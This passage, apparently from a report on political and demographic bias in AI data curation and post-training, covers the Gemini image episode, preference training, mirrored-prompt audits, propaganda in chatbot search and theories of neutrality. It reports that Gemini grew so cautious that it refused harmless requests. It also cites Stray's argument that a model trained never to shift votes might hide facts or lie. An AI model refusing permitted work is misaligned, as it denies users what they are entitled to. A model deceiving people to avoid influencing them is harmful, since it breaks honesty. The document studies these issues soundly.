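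In real photographs of celebrities, half the women and about 7% of the men had blond hair. Balancing raised accuracy for the worst group from 31% to 67%, still well below the overall accuracy of 84%. Further tests pointed to another factor that the researchers had not balanced. Nobody can list every such factor in a web-scale dataset, and a generator has to reproduce the whole picture, so the second condition is unlikely to hold there. Balancing is still worth doing, since it more than doubled the worst group's accuracy here, but equal counts are weak evidence that the result is fair.

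### The Gemini episode

Google took a different approach with its chatbot, Gemini, by tuning the product itself to draw a range of people. In February 2024, three weeks after launching the image generation feature, the company stopped it from drawing people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*, reported complaints that Gemini misrepresented the race of historical figures. Gizmodo (2024) mentioned images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparent refusals to draw white people.

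Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Raghavan said that the tuning did not allow for prompts where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. The explanation did not include how the tuning worked.

The episode shows a weakness of general rules about output. Reweighting only changes how much existing pictures count, so balancing pictures of teachers will not add Black Vikings to a dataset that has few. A rule that applies to every request for a person has no such limit, because a generator can combine a role and an appearance that were never paired in its training data. This helps someone who wants a picture of a woman mechanic, but it produces false pictures of the German army in 1943.

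Balancing the training data would not guarantee historical accuracy either, because a generator can still draw combinations that were not in its training pictures. But balancing lets a curator set a different target for each kind of picture before training, whereas a product has to detect when the request arrives that "a Viking" needs different treatment from "a teacher".

### What is the right distribution?

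Raghavan separated requests such as "someone walking a dog", for which users probably want a range of people, from those that specify a kind of person or a historical setting. "A pope" belongs with the historical requests. Every Catholic pope has been a man, so a set of pictures in which half are women would misinform anyone who wanted to know what popes look like. Users who want a picture of a female pope, for example for a novel's cover, can ask for one.

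Images generated from the prompt "a doctor" could follow either of the targets that the first section gave for engineers, half women or the share of women in the workforce. The workforce share differs between countries, but people in each might use the same prompt. A request for one picture produces one doctor, so any such target can apply only across many requests.

Researchers have not agreed on a reference point. Seshadri and colleagues measured distance from 50%, while Alabdulmohsin and colleagues let the user of their algorithm choose the target. Generators can follow almost any instruction, so technical limits do not determine the choice. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) steered one towards 70% men as a demonstration.

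No single rule works for both prompts. Equal shares for every role would make half the popes women. Matching the historical record would depict popes accurately but keep women rare among engineers, which many curators want to change. A curator can apply one rule to occupations that anyone may enter and another to groups whose members are historically documented, but some prompts could fall under either rule. Every American president so far has been a man, but a person who asks for "an American president" may be illustrating a history book or a story set in 2060.

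## Does later training undo what the corpus taught?

Google tried to make Gemini's pictures more varied by tuning the product instead of balancing its data. Developers of text assistants also depend heavily on post-training, a later stage that could correct a leaning from the corpus or add a new one. The Grokipedia experiment showed that text added late can shift a model's politics substantially. Post-training data is also much easier to curate because there is far less of it. The training methods described below used from about a thousand to a few thousand prompts.

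### How examples and preferences change a base model

A base model given the opening "Rent control is" might continue like a tenants' newsletter or an economics textbook, because its corpus contained both. Later training starts with examples that each pair a request with a good reply. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it learns to answer any request with a similar reply, and it picks up the examples' tone and layout along with their content.

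Preference data then teaches the model which of two acceptable replies to give. Training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable, while a penalty stops the model from moving too far from its starting point. Suppose a share *q* of raters prefer answer A to answer B. In the standard mathematical account of this training, the ideal result is

odds after training = odds before × (*q*/(1 − *q*))^(1/β),

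where the odds are the probability of A divided by the probability of B, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose A opens with the case for rent control, B opens with the case against, and the model starts out equally likely to give either. If 60% of raters prefer A and β is 0.1, a common setting, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1. The model would choose A over B 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this limit, but a modest majority among raters can still become a nearly fixed habit in the model.

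The raters judge partly by guidelines that developers give them. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) aims for opposing views to be treated with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) rules out political bias in any direction. Where such guidelines don't settle a question, raters rely on their own sense of what is fair or well put.

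Other models now do much of this work, writing the example answers or scoring replies in place of human raters. A developer who uses another company's model to score replies adopts some of that company's judgement about what makes an answer fair.

### One model before and after

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compares the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with the assistant that Meta made from it using example answers and preference data.

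At each step, this model represents text as a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam fitted a probe, a simple classifier that finds the weighted sum of these numbers that best separates Republican from Democratic tweets in a set of 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The weights define a direction inside the model, and a text's position along it is its partisan score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. Given one tweet from each party, the probe scores the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time.

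Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be" and "The best way to cook a steak is". The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. The assistant's ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, less than a quarter as wide.

That figure depends heavily on one prompt, about the conservative Heritage Foundation, on which the base model scored highest. The standard deviation, a measure of spread that is less sensitive to extremes, fell from 0.235 to 0.07. Without the Heritage prompt, the first figure would be about 0.20, still almost three times the second.

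The text also changed. The base model wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", but also that Medicare for All, a plan for universal public health insurance, would be a disaster. It seemed to write each sentence as its typical author would, so it was partisan but not consistently on one side. The assistant called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and began listing arguments for and against. Both versions gave similar advice about steak.

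Tam found that the partisan direction remains in the assistant, where it still separates the two parties' tweets. When Tam pushed both versions' internal activity towards partisan themes, such as attacks on Joe Biden, the base model's text took up those themes but the assistant's stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training disconnected the model's partisan knowledge from its writing without removing it. The leaning can therefore resurface.

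This is one small model from 2024, and other developers use different raters and methods. Tam also fitted the probe only to the assistant, and the base model may represent partisanship along a somewhat different direction. This makes the base model's scores hard to interpret, although its text did tend to match them.

The score also depends on style. The assistant's answers were balanced, but their average score was 0.17, on the Republican side. Tam traced most of this offset to a constant that reflects the average congressional tweet, and some of the rest to formal writing with numbered points, which was more common in the Republican tweets. The assistant's uniform format may also explain part of the fourfold shrinkage.

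### How one-sided data can produce balanced answers

The political audit found that post-training data is more one-sided than pretraining data. This finding and Tam's result could both be true of a single model, although they seem to conflict. The two studies examined different models, and Meta has not published Llama's post-training data.

Only a small part of post-training data is political. The rest teaches the model to be courteous, organised and cautious, and the model can apply that manner to politics. Even refusals to stereotype a group, which are supposedly left-leaning, may teach this manner, since a model that has learned to refuse can also refuse to insult evangelical Christians.

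The measured leaning also depends on the type of test. Many studies use a forced-choice questionnaire such as the Political Compass, where the model must agree or disagree with each statement. A model that would otherwise summarise both sides has to pick one, so a slight tilt can look like a strong one. If a model gives the left-wing option a 55% probability on each of 62 statements and always reports its more probable answer, it will choose that option all 62 times. Models also tend to agree with statements, which distorts the result unless the test includes reversed statements.

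Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may come from this format, but the format probably doesn't explain all of it. In a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. Hall's team also found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral, and that more users trusted the result.

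Questionnaires show which way a model leans when it has to choose, but few people use a chatbot that way. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations. About 0.51% of the American ones concerned elections or voting, and only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions such as where a candidate stood on an issue. Open questions are closer to this kind of use than questionnaires are.

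The wording of an open question can itself carry a political signal. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, September 2026) tested ten models on ten contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, using pairs of questions that differed only in contested terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed ones.

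Each wording moved answers towards the side that prefers its term, and the average gap between them was 0.74 points on a five-point scale. Adding a one-sided premise, such as pressure on public services or a boost to economic growth, moved answers apart by 1.14 points. The premise result is harder to interpret because the two versions were separate statements, and a model may reasonably agree with parts of both. Contested terms are not perfect synonyms either, since "illegal" describes the person as well as their paperwork.

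These effects also appeared in open-text answers, so letting a model write freely does not guarantee balance. A model can summarise both sides of a neutrally worded question and still take a side when the wording favours one. A single number therefore cannot describe such a model's leaning, and an audit that uses one wording per question will miss part of its behaviour.

### Asking a wider range of raters

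If preference data reflects the raters' judgement, one remedy is to recruit more varied raters. PRISM, a dataset that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, records how 1,500 people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 models in 8,011 live conversations. The team encouraged participants to discuss values and controversial subjects, and linked each rating to a profile of the person who gave it. They found that the choice of raters affects which models rank highest.

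A second project, Community Alignment, began in 2025 with a survey of about 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied more than the answers of 21 leading models. This is a problem for collecting preference data, because two answers from the same model are often so alike that neither matches what a rater wants. The team therefore prompted models to give deliberately different answers, which helped training methods learn varied preferences. They then collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

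Recruiting varied raters is not enough to produce varied answers. In the example above, 40% of raters preferred to start with the case against rent control, but training on the pooled comparisons nearly eliminated that answer. A developer would also have to change how the ratings are combined, for instance by rewarding answers that people on both sides rate well. Neither project tried to correct a left-right leaning, so it is uncertain how far such data would shift one.

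### Training on mirrored prompts

A summary can look balanced and still favor one side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models for this with mirrored prompts, which make the same request about two subjects on opposite sides of politics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a detailed critique of Christianity but declined to make what it called a blanket attack on Islam, offering narrower criticisms instead. A user who saw only one of these answers might find it reasonable.

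The researchers used another model to score the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high when the two answers in a pair use similar framing, caveats and tone. Helpfulness consistency is high when the answers engage fully with the request. A model needs to score well on both, because one that hedges about everything would have high sentiment consistency, and one that argues whatever the user wants would have high helpfulness consistency.

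They then trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning on roughly 500 prompts for each goal. For the sentiment prompts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic. It then judged where Qwen's answers fell between the two and gave the highest score to those at the midpoint. The program multiplied this score by a helpfulness score, so a balanced answer that avoided the question scored little or nothing.

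| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

Those are large gains from about a thousand prompts, and they put a fairly small model ahead of every leading model in the comparison. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, which reduces the risk that Qwen had only learned to produce answers that Gemini scores highly. The ranking of models also held up with other judges.

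The name "helpfulness consistency" is misleading, because the metric averages the helpfulness of all the answers rather than comparing the two sides. A model that refused everything would treat both sides identically but score zero. Still, a score of 95.1% means the average gap between the sides is at most about 10 points, because if one side scored 100%, the other would score 90.2%.

The method also depends on two debatable judgements. Gemini's two sample answers determine where the middle is, so a mild left-wing sample and an extreme right-wing one would shift the middle to the right. The researchers also decide which subjects count as political counterparts. Obama and Reagan had different records, so a fair account of each might differ in tone.

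### Keeping slanted examples but labelling them

Sometimes a developer has only slanted training examples. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tested whether labels could limit the harm, much as labels on toxic documents let a developer ask a model for non-toxic text. They wrote 3,240 pairs of political prompts and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt from one of four editorial positions, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then trained three kinds of Llama 3.1 8B assistant on these answers, with no labels, with the correct label on each prompt, or with the labels shuffled.

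In the test, they asked for answers under the label "unbiased", which had never appeared in training. A Claude model then graded 1,350 new pairs of requests from opposing perspectives:

| Training | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |
| No slanted training | 82.0% | 8.7% |

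Correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training. Shuffled labels didn't help, so the gain came from the information in the labels, not the extra words. But the original assistant, given the same request for unbiased answers, was still clearly the most even-handed. A developer who can do without slanted examples should leave them out, unless refusals matter more than balance.

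If the four positions were about equally common in the unlabelled result, the progressive and conservative examples were roughly equal in number but still didn't cancel out in the model's behaviour. Balancing slanted answers may therefore teach a model to write both kinds of slanted answer instead of fair ones. Labels would be most useful for scarce viewpoints, such as the 20 right-leaning answers in the earlier reweighting example, because a curator could keep them all without presenting any as neutral.

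Claude models both wrote the training answers and did the grading, so the grading may have favoured a familiar style. Harris and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, but they tested only one small model.

### The developers' own tests

Harris and colleagues used a test that Anthropic publishes. It gives a model matching requests from opposing political perspectives, and a second model judges whether the first handled both equally well. In November, Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

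Llama 4's low score may depend partly on the grader. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check in which GPT-5 graded answers to 250 of the prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader disagreed most about Llama 4, because GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

Anthropic's latest even-handedness score is 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, could not find how many mirrored prompt pairs the company used or which model graded them. It ran 36 pairs of its own through Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and an outside judge rated between 34 and 36 as even-handed. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is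 compatible with a true rate from about 82% to 98%.

The newest models score 99% on this test, so it can no longer show much improvement. Their scores also don't settle whether they are even-handed, since the leading models that Phan and colleagues tested scored between 25% and 47% on the tone and framing of mirrored answers. The results differ largely because the tests define equal treatment differently (see "Can a dataset be politically neutral?").

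OpenAI uses a different test, which scores individual answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. In October 2025 it reported that GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) adds that the models stayed close to objective on neutral prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, so a test with only neutral prompts would have missed most of the bias.

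OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use show signs of political bias, MediaPost reported. That estimate covers all answers, including those about recipes and code. In Anthropic's sample, about 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share is similar for ChatGPT, up to about one in 575 political answers could show signs of bias. That is still rare, but the figure depends on the threshold OpenAI's automated grader uses for bias.

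These scores depend on the whole product as well as the training data. According to Fortune, Anthropic also put rules about unsolicited opinions and neutral terms into Claude's system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation. Readers can't tell from a good score how much of the balance would remain without those rules.

### Pages that no curator chose

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. The pages they find affect the answer directly, and no curator has filtered or balanced them. State media is easier to crawl than paywalled newspapers, and *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that this difference in access affects these searches too. Audits of Russian government narratives differ on how often this matters.

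The Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses disinformation risk online, published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* in October 2026. GDI tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village. Russia had not, but the only reports on the subject said that it had.

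Claude and Mistral each gave 128 answers about contested or false claims, and repeated the claim in 70% and 71% of them, respectively. Many of those answers named the source or added a warning. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all its answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all its answers). The models were also inconsistent. For example, when asked about Volnoye eight times, Mistral sometimes denied the claim and sometimes stated it as fact.

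Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion from a much larger test. Their system generated 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and from news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even on questions about the propaganda's themes, fewer than 10% of answers agreed with the Kremlin's narrative, and the rate was lower for ordinary questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

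The choice of questions explains much of the disagreement. GDI deliberately chose subjects on which a search finds little except Kremlin-aligned sites, while many of Greene and Shapiro's questions concern events that reliable outlets have covered at length. The audits also count different things, since GDI's 70% includes answers that attribute a claim to Moscow and then cast doubt on it. Greene and Shapiro's larger study is the better guide to what a typical user will see, while GDI's study shows what can happen when a user asks about an obscure village. Neither study shows how often people ask such questions.

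Curators could block known propaganda sites from search results. GDI tested this on Claude with a blocklist of 191 sites. Those sites appeared in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the blocklist, and for only one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), but 34 answers are too few to rule out a modest effect.

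## Can a dataset be politically neutral?

The tests of assistants gave conflicting results partly because they defined equal treatment differently. Datasets have the same problem, and an invented example shows that much of it comes from simple arithmetic.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to charge drivers who enter its centre at rush hour. Residents support the charge by 60% to 40%, and transport specialists support it by 95% to 5%. A curator finds 1,000 web documents that take a side, with 750 in favour and 250 against. The four balance targets from the first section give these results:

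| Target | In favour | Against | Weight of a document against, relative to one in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the crawl as found) | 750 | 250 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 500 | 500 | 3 |
| Public shares | 600 | 400 | 2 |
| Expert shares | 950 | 50 | 0.16 |
| Minimum coverage of 100 per side | 100 to 900 | 100 to 900 | Any within those limits |

Equal shares, shares that match public opinion and shares that match expert opinion each require a different split, so a dataset can meet only one of these standards. The curator also cannot bring the crawl closer to all three at once. Giving more weight to the documents against the charge brings the data closer to equal shares and to public opinion but further from expert opinion, and giving them less weight does the reverse.

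Minimum coverage is easier to combine with the rest. Requiring at least 100 documents per side rules out only the specialists' split, and requiring at least 50 rules out none of the splits. But a minimum doesn't settle the proportions, which people usually disagree about.

### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political views over others, and argues that no AI system can fully achieve it. It draws on two philosophers who wrote about governments. John Rawls described a neutral state as one that does nothing intended to promote one general view of the good life over another. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), argued that strict political neutrality is impossible.

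Part of the argument is that neutrality itself involves values, such as tolerance and civility. That is true, and people who reject tolerance will not regard a tolerant dataset as neutral. But a judge who believes in fair trials can still be impartial between the two parties. Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that neutrality of justification, in which the reasons for a rule do not assume that one way of life is better than another, may be possible for people who already accept tolerance.

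They also argue that the centre is itself a position, because moderates have political views too. The centre is also hard to locate. *Clash of Languages* (2026) estimated a neutral point for 11 models on 14 topics in 16 languages. On every topic, the neutral point differed between languages, even though the prompts were otherwise the same.

This objection is stronger against a single answer than against a dataset, because an answer halfway between two camps takes a third position. A dataset can include 500 documents for the charge and 500 against it without any moderate ones, although the curator still has to choose the proportions.

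Doing nothing does not avoid that choice. Fisher and colleagues argue that inaction favours the stronger side, and leaving the crawl alone does preserve supporters' three-to-one majority. Whether this favours supporters depends on the comparison, because their share is larger than an equal split would give them but smaller than the specialists' split would. Iwasa, in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, attributes a similar point to Raz, that both helping and not helping can be neutral or non-neutral. No curator is inactive anyway, since a crawler and several filters have shaped the text before anyone counts opinions.

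Finally, Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can fully verify neutrality, because the effects of a decision are uncertain and a decision-maker's real intentions are hidden. This is a good reason to doubt a company that calls its data neutral, but a dataset could be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. Some checks are still possible. Curators can publish their rules. Researchers can compare models trained with and without a change to the data, as in the encyclopedia experiment, but they cannot trace the effects all the way to an election.

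Having no effect on how people vote would be a bad goal for a model. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, points out that a model trained never to shift anyone's voting intention would try to stop people from changing their minds, if necessary by hiding important facts or lying.

### Impossible, or several things at once?

The argument shows that no dataset is neutral in every sense, but one might still be neutral in a particular sense. Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. According to Dai and Xiao's *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he held that the three cannot all hold together. Rawls thought his own theory of justice achieved neutrality of aim, but he considered neutrality of effect impossible because a society's institutions inevitably make some ways of life more popular than others.

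Curators face a version of this conflict. A quality filter is neutral in procedure because it applies the same rule to every document, but it can still remove more of one group's writing than another's. A curator who counts each document opposing the charge three times gives the two sides equal shares, but only by treating their documents differently.

Dai and Xiao compare political neutrality with fairness, where mathematicians have proved that some definitions conflict. Suppose a program flags people who seem likely to default on a loan. In one group 50 of 100 people will default, and in another 20 of 100 will. In both groups the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags are defaulters. It wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable borrowers in the first group, or 20%, but only 4 of the 80 in the second, or 5%. No program can make all three rates the same for both groups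 unless the groups default equally often or its predictions are perfect. The share targets for the traffic charge have a similar exception, since they match if residents and specialists both split evenly.

The conflict between fairness measures is often mild in practice. Dai and Xiao cite tests on 18 datasets in which many models came close to satisfying several conflicting measures. The conflict is greater in the traffic example. The best compromise between 50%, 60% and 95% in favour is 72.5%, which is 22.5 points away from both the lowest and highest targets. The crawl as found, at 75%, is almost as good a compromise, since it is at most 25 points from any target.

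Dai and Xiao recommend that developers keep conflicting measures instead of choosing one, because each reflects what some group of people means by the concept. A curator can easily do this when reporting on a dataset, by publishing its distance from every target, but the finished dataset can have only one ratio.

### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues think developers should still try to approximate neutrality. They quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Iwasa, however, reads Raz as arguing that a state can neither achieve nor approximate neutrality.

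A dataset can be more or less neutral only relative to a particular target. In the traffic example, if the curator's target is the split in public opinion, a dataset with 650 documents in favour is closer to it than one with 750. But going from 750 to 650 moves the dataset further from the split among specialists, which makes it less neutral by that standard.

Four of the eight approximations of neutrality apply to single answers. A model can refuse a political question, give a related reply that avoids the question, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Three apply to a whole system, which can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own leaning, or disclose its biases. The last relies on a market in which people can choose between systems with different leanings.

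Most of these are rules about answers, and none sets a ratio of documents. Presenting all reasonable views requires a minimum amount of text about each, enough for a model to learn from. Labels can be attached to documents as well as answers, as in the experiment with slanted training examples described earlier. A model can reflect each user's leaning only through changes made after pretraining, because all its users share one corpus. A market of different systems would work best if developers trained on politically different text, but the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues audited had nearly the same pattern of policy stances.

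### Facts, values and false balance

Giving each side equal space can mislead people when the evidence strongly favours one of them, a problem called false balance. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine in the United States required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall's essay *AI’s Political Architecture* notes that such neutrality risks giving fringe views equal airtime. It adds that many people think the doctrine led broadcasters to avoid controversy. A rule that demanded equal shares on every topic could similarly tempt curators to delete controversial topics, since that would be the easiest way to comply.

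One response is to separate facts from values. Transport specialists may know whether the charge would reduce traffic, but they have no special authority on whether it is fair to charge a nurse as much as a banker. A curator could use expert shares for the factual question and equal or public shares for the question of values. But a single newspaper column often argues about both, and a specialist's support for the charge may combine a forecast about traffic with a view about fairness.

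Someone also has to decide which questions are settled, and that person has political views too. When Fisher and colleagues tested how models handle different kinds of question, they decided that models should give direct answers to questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8% of the time. Claude's answers look like false balance if the declaration is settled, but political parties disagree about how far its rights to seek asylum and to paid holidays should extend. The researchers described their choice of desired answers as subjective.

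Economics offers a partial test, because published studies answer some questions that divide left and right. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) starts with 10,490 findings about cause and effect from leading economics and finance journals. Without seeing the results, four language models predicted what supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would each expect. For example, the free-market view is that raising the minimum wage reduces hiring, while the interventionist view is that employment does not fall.

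The two sides' expectations differed for 1,056 findings, and the published result matched one side's expectation in 878 of them. The team asked 20 models to predict the results. On average, the models were right 70.3% of the time when the result matched the interventionist view and 59.8% of the time when it matched the market view. Seventeen of the 20 models were more accurate on results that matched the interventionist view. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the exceptions and did slightly better on results that matched the market view. The overall gap shrank only to 9.5 points when the researchers compared questions of similar difficulty. By topic, the gap ranged from 1 point on trade to about 20 on health care.

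This apparent ideological bias may partly reflect the published results, 57.7% of which are on the interventionist side. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the others, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time, would score 70.4% on the interventionist results and 59.6% on the rest, almost exactly the real averages. The comparison is rough, because the real models could also answer that there was no effect or a mixed one. It also doesn't explain why the real models' mistakes leaned somewhat towards intervention, especially among the open-weight models, since the hypothetical model would make equal numbers of mistakes in each direction.

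Giving both sides equal shares of the text is a reasonable precaution when the evidence is mixed, but it makes a model much less accurate when the evidence is lopsided. If a curator balanced the text so that the same imaginary model guessed evenly, the gap between the two groups would disappear and overall accuracy would fall by less than one point. If the published results instead split 95 to 5, the model would be right on 50% of its guesses if it guessed evenly, compared with about 90% if it guessed in proportion to the evidence.

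Published findings are a better guide to the effects of a minimum wage than a count of web pages, but they are not perfectly neutral either. Economists choose what to study, journal editors choose what to print, and later work can overturn a result.

### All views, the user's view or the public's view

Research on pluralistic alignment, the attempt to make AI serve people with different values, does not look for a single correct answer to disputes about values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims:

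- Overton pluralism: the model presents every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular perspective on request, which could be the user's own.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population does.

An Overton-pluralistic model asked about the traffic charge would give every resident the arguments for and against it. A steerable model would argue for whichever side the resident preferred. A distributional model would support the charge in 60% of conversations and oppose it in 40%, so it could match public opinion overall while showing each resident only one side.

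The first aim requires text that explains each view well, but not in any fixed proportion. The model must also learn to combine views in one answer, so much of the work happens in post-training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trained a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system had combined the output of several models. The main objection is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, warn that excluding views judged unreasonable can silence marginalised groups. Long lists of views can also overwhelm readers.

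To make a model steerable, a curator would label documents by perspective or record who gave each rating in the preference data. Ziems and colleagues worry that a model that follows its user's views will create an echo chamber. A model that argues a user's side well may leave that user no better informed about the other side.

Distributional pluralism corresponds most directly to public shares, and it depends most on how many documents of each kind the corpus contains. Ziems and colleagues note that base models already partly reflect the spread of opinion in their pretraining data. Post-training can undo this, as the earlier calculation with a 60% majority of raters showed.

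Developers who try to match the public must also decide which public to match. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that they state whose judgements define success, for example those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group. The city's residents support the charge, but commuters from the suburbs, who would pay much of it, might not.

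### Letting both sides judge the answers

Stray, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, proposes defining neutrality by how people react to an answer. Under this standard, which he calls maximum equal approval, the best answer to a contested question is the one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible.

The formal version uses a Pareto frontier. Let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be an answer's approval from each side. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Among the answers on the frontier, the neutral one has the smallest difference |*s*₁ − *s*₂|. Without the frontier condition, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

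Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and school vouchers. They adapted 200 questions from Reddit posts, many of them emotionally or politically charged, and generated eight answers to each. Participants stated their own position on an issue and then rated one answer without knowing which model wrote it. These are the average approval scores for some of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

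| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary answer | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's ordinary answers were about equally popular with both sides, but both preferred answers that gave each side a paragraph. Those balanced answers came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. They scored only about 0.06 below answers that argued the participant's own side, so a developer might not lose many users by choosing balance. Some issues were harder than the average. On abortion, for example, conservatives' approval fell by 26% when the answer included the other side, apparently because they objected to any mention of it.

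The researchers defined the sides separately for each issue instead of by party. This matters because opinions on some issues, such as labour unions and the death penalty, only loosely matched the general divide between liberals and conservatives. The results come from one country, and the researchers tested only eight answers per question, so better answers may exist.

This definition gives little guidance on pretraining, since few people would approve of a column that attacks their position, however useful it is to a model. It would change the post-training data, because developers would record each rater's position on the issue and favour answers that both sides rate highly, instead of pooling the votes. The 40% who oppose the traffic charge would then count as much as the 60% who support it.

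One objection is that people can approve of false answers. The study avoided purely factual questions. Stray and colleagues expect that participants would mark down misleading arguments from the other side, which would make answers more accurate, but they have not tested this. Even if participants caught the other side's errors, they might miss errors that both sides share.

Another objection is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the advantage of the powerful. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval gives a minority more influence than its numbers would, and that people often disagree about which side has more power. They also need a rule for which groups count as sides. One option they discuss guarantees representation to any group with a common outlook that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. With ten sides, a tenth of the population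 would be enough. This rule allocates representation by population rather than evidence, so the near-unanimous transport specialists would get no extra weight.

In the user study from the previous section, Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer asked about slant instead of approval. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, and more than 10,000 Americans judged the answers. For 18 of the questions, users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Many Democrats agreed, which makes the result more convincing because people with strong views tend to see even fair coverage as biased against their own side.

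A curator could use such judgements to select example answers that neither party considers slanted. But an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts, and a refusal may seem neutral without helping anyone. Hall's team argues that dislike of the facts had little effect on its results, because most of its questions depended on values and members of both parties noticed a slant. The team also found that language models were poor at predicting which answers people would see as biased. Curators who use a model to screen their data for slant therefore need to check its judgements against people's.

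### Lawful opinions

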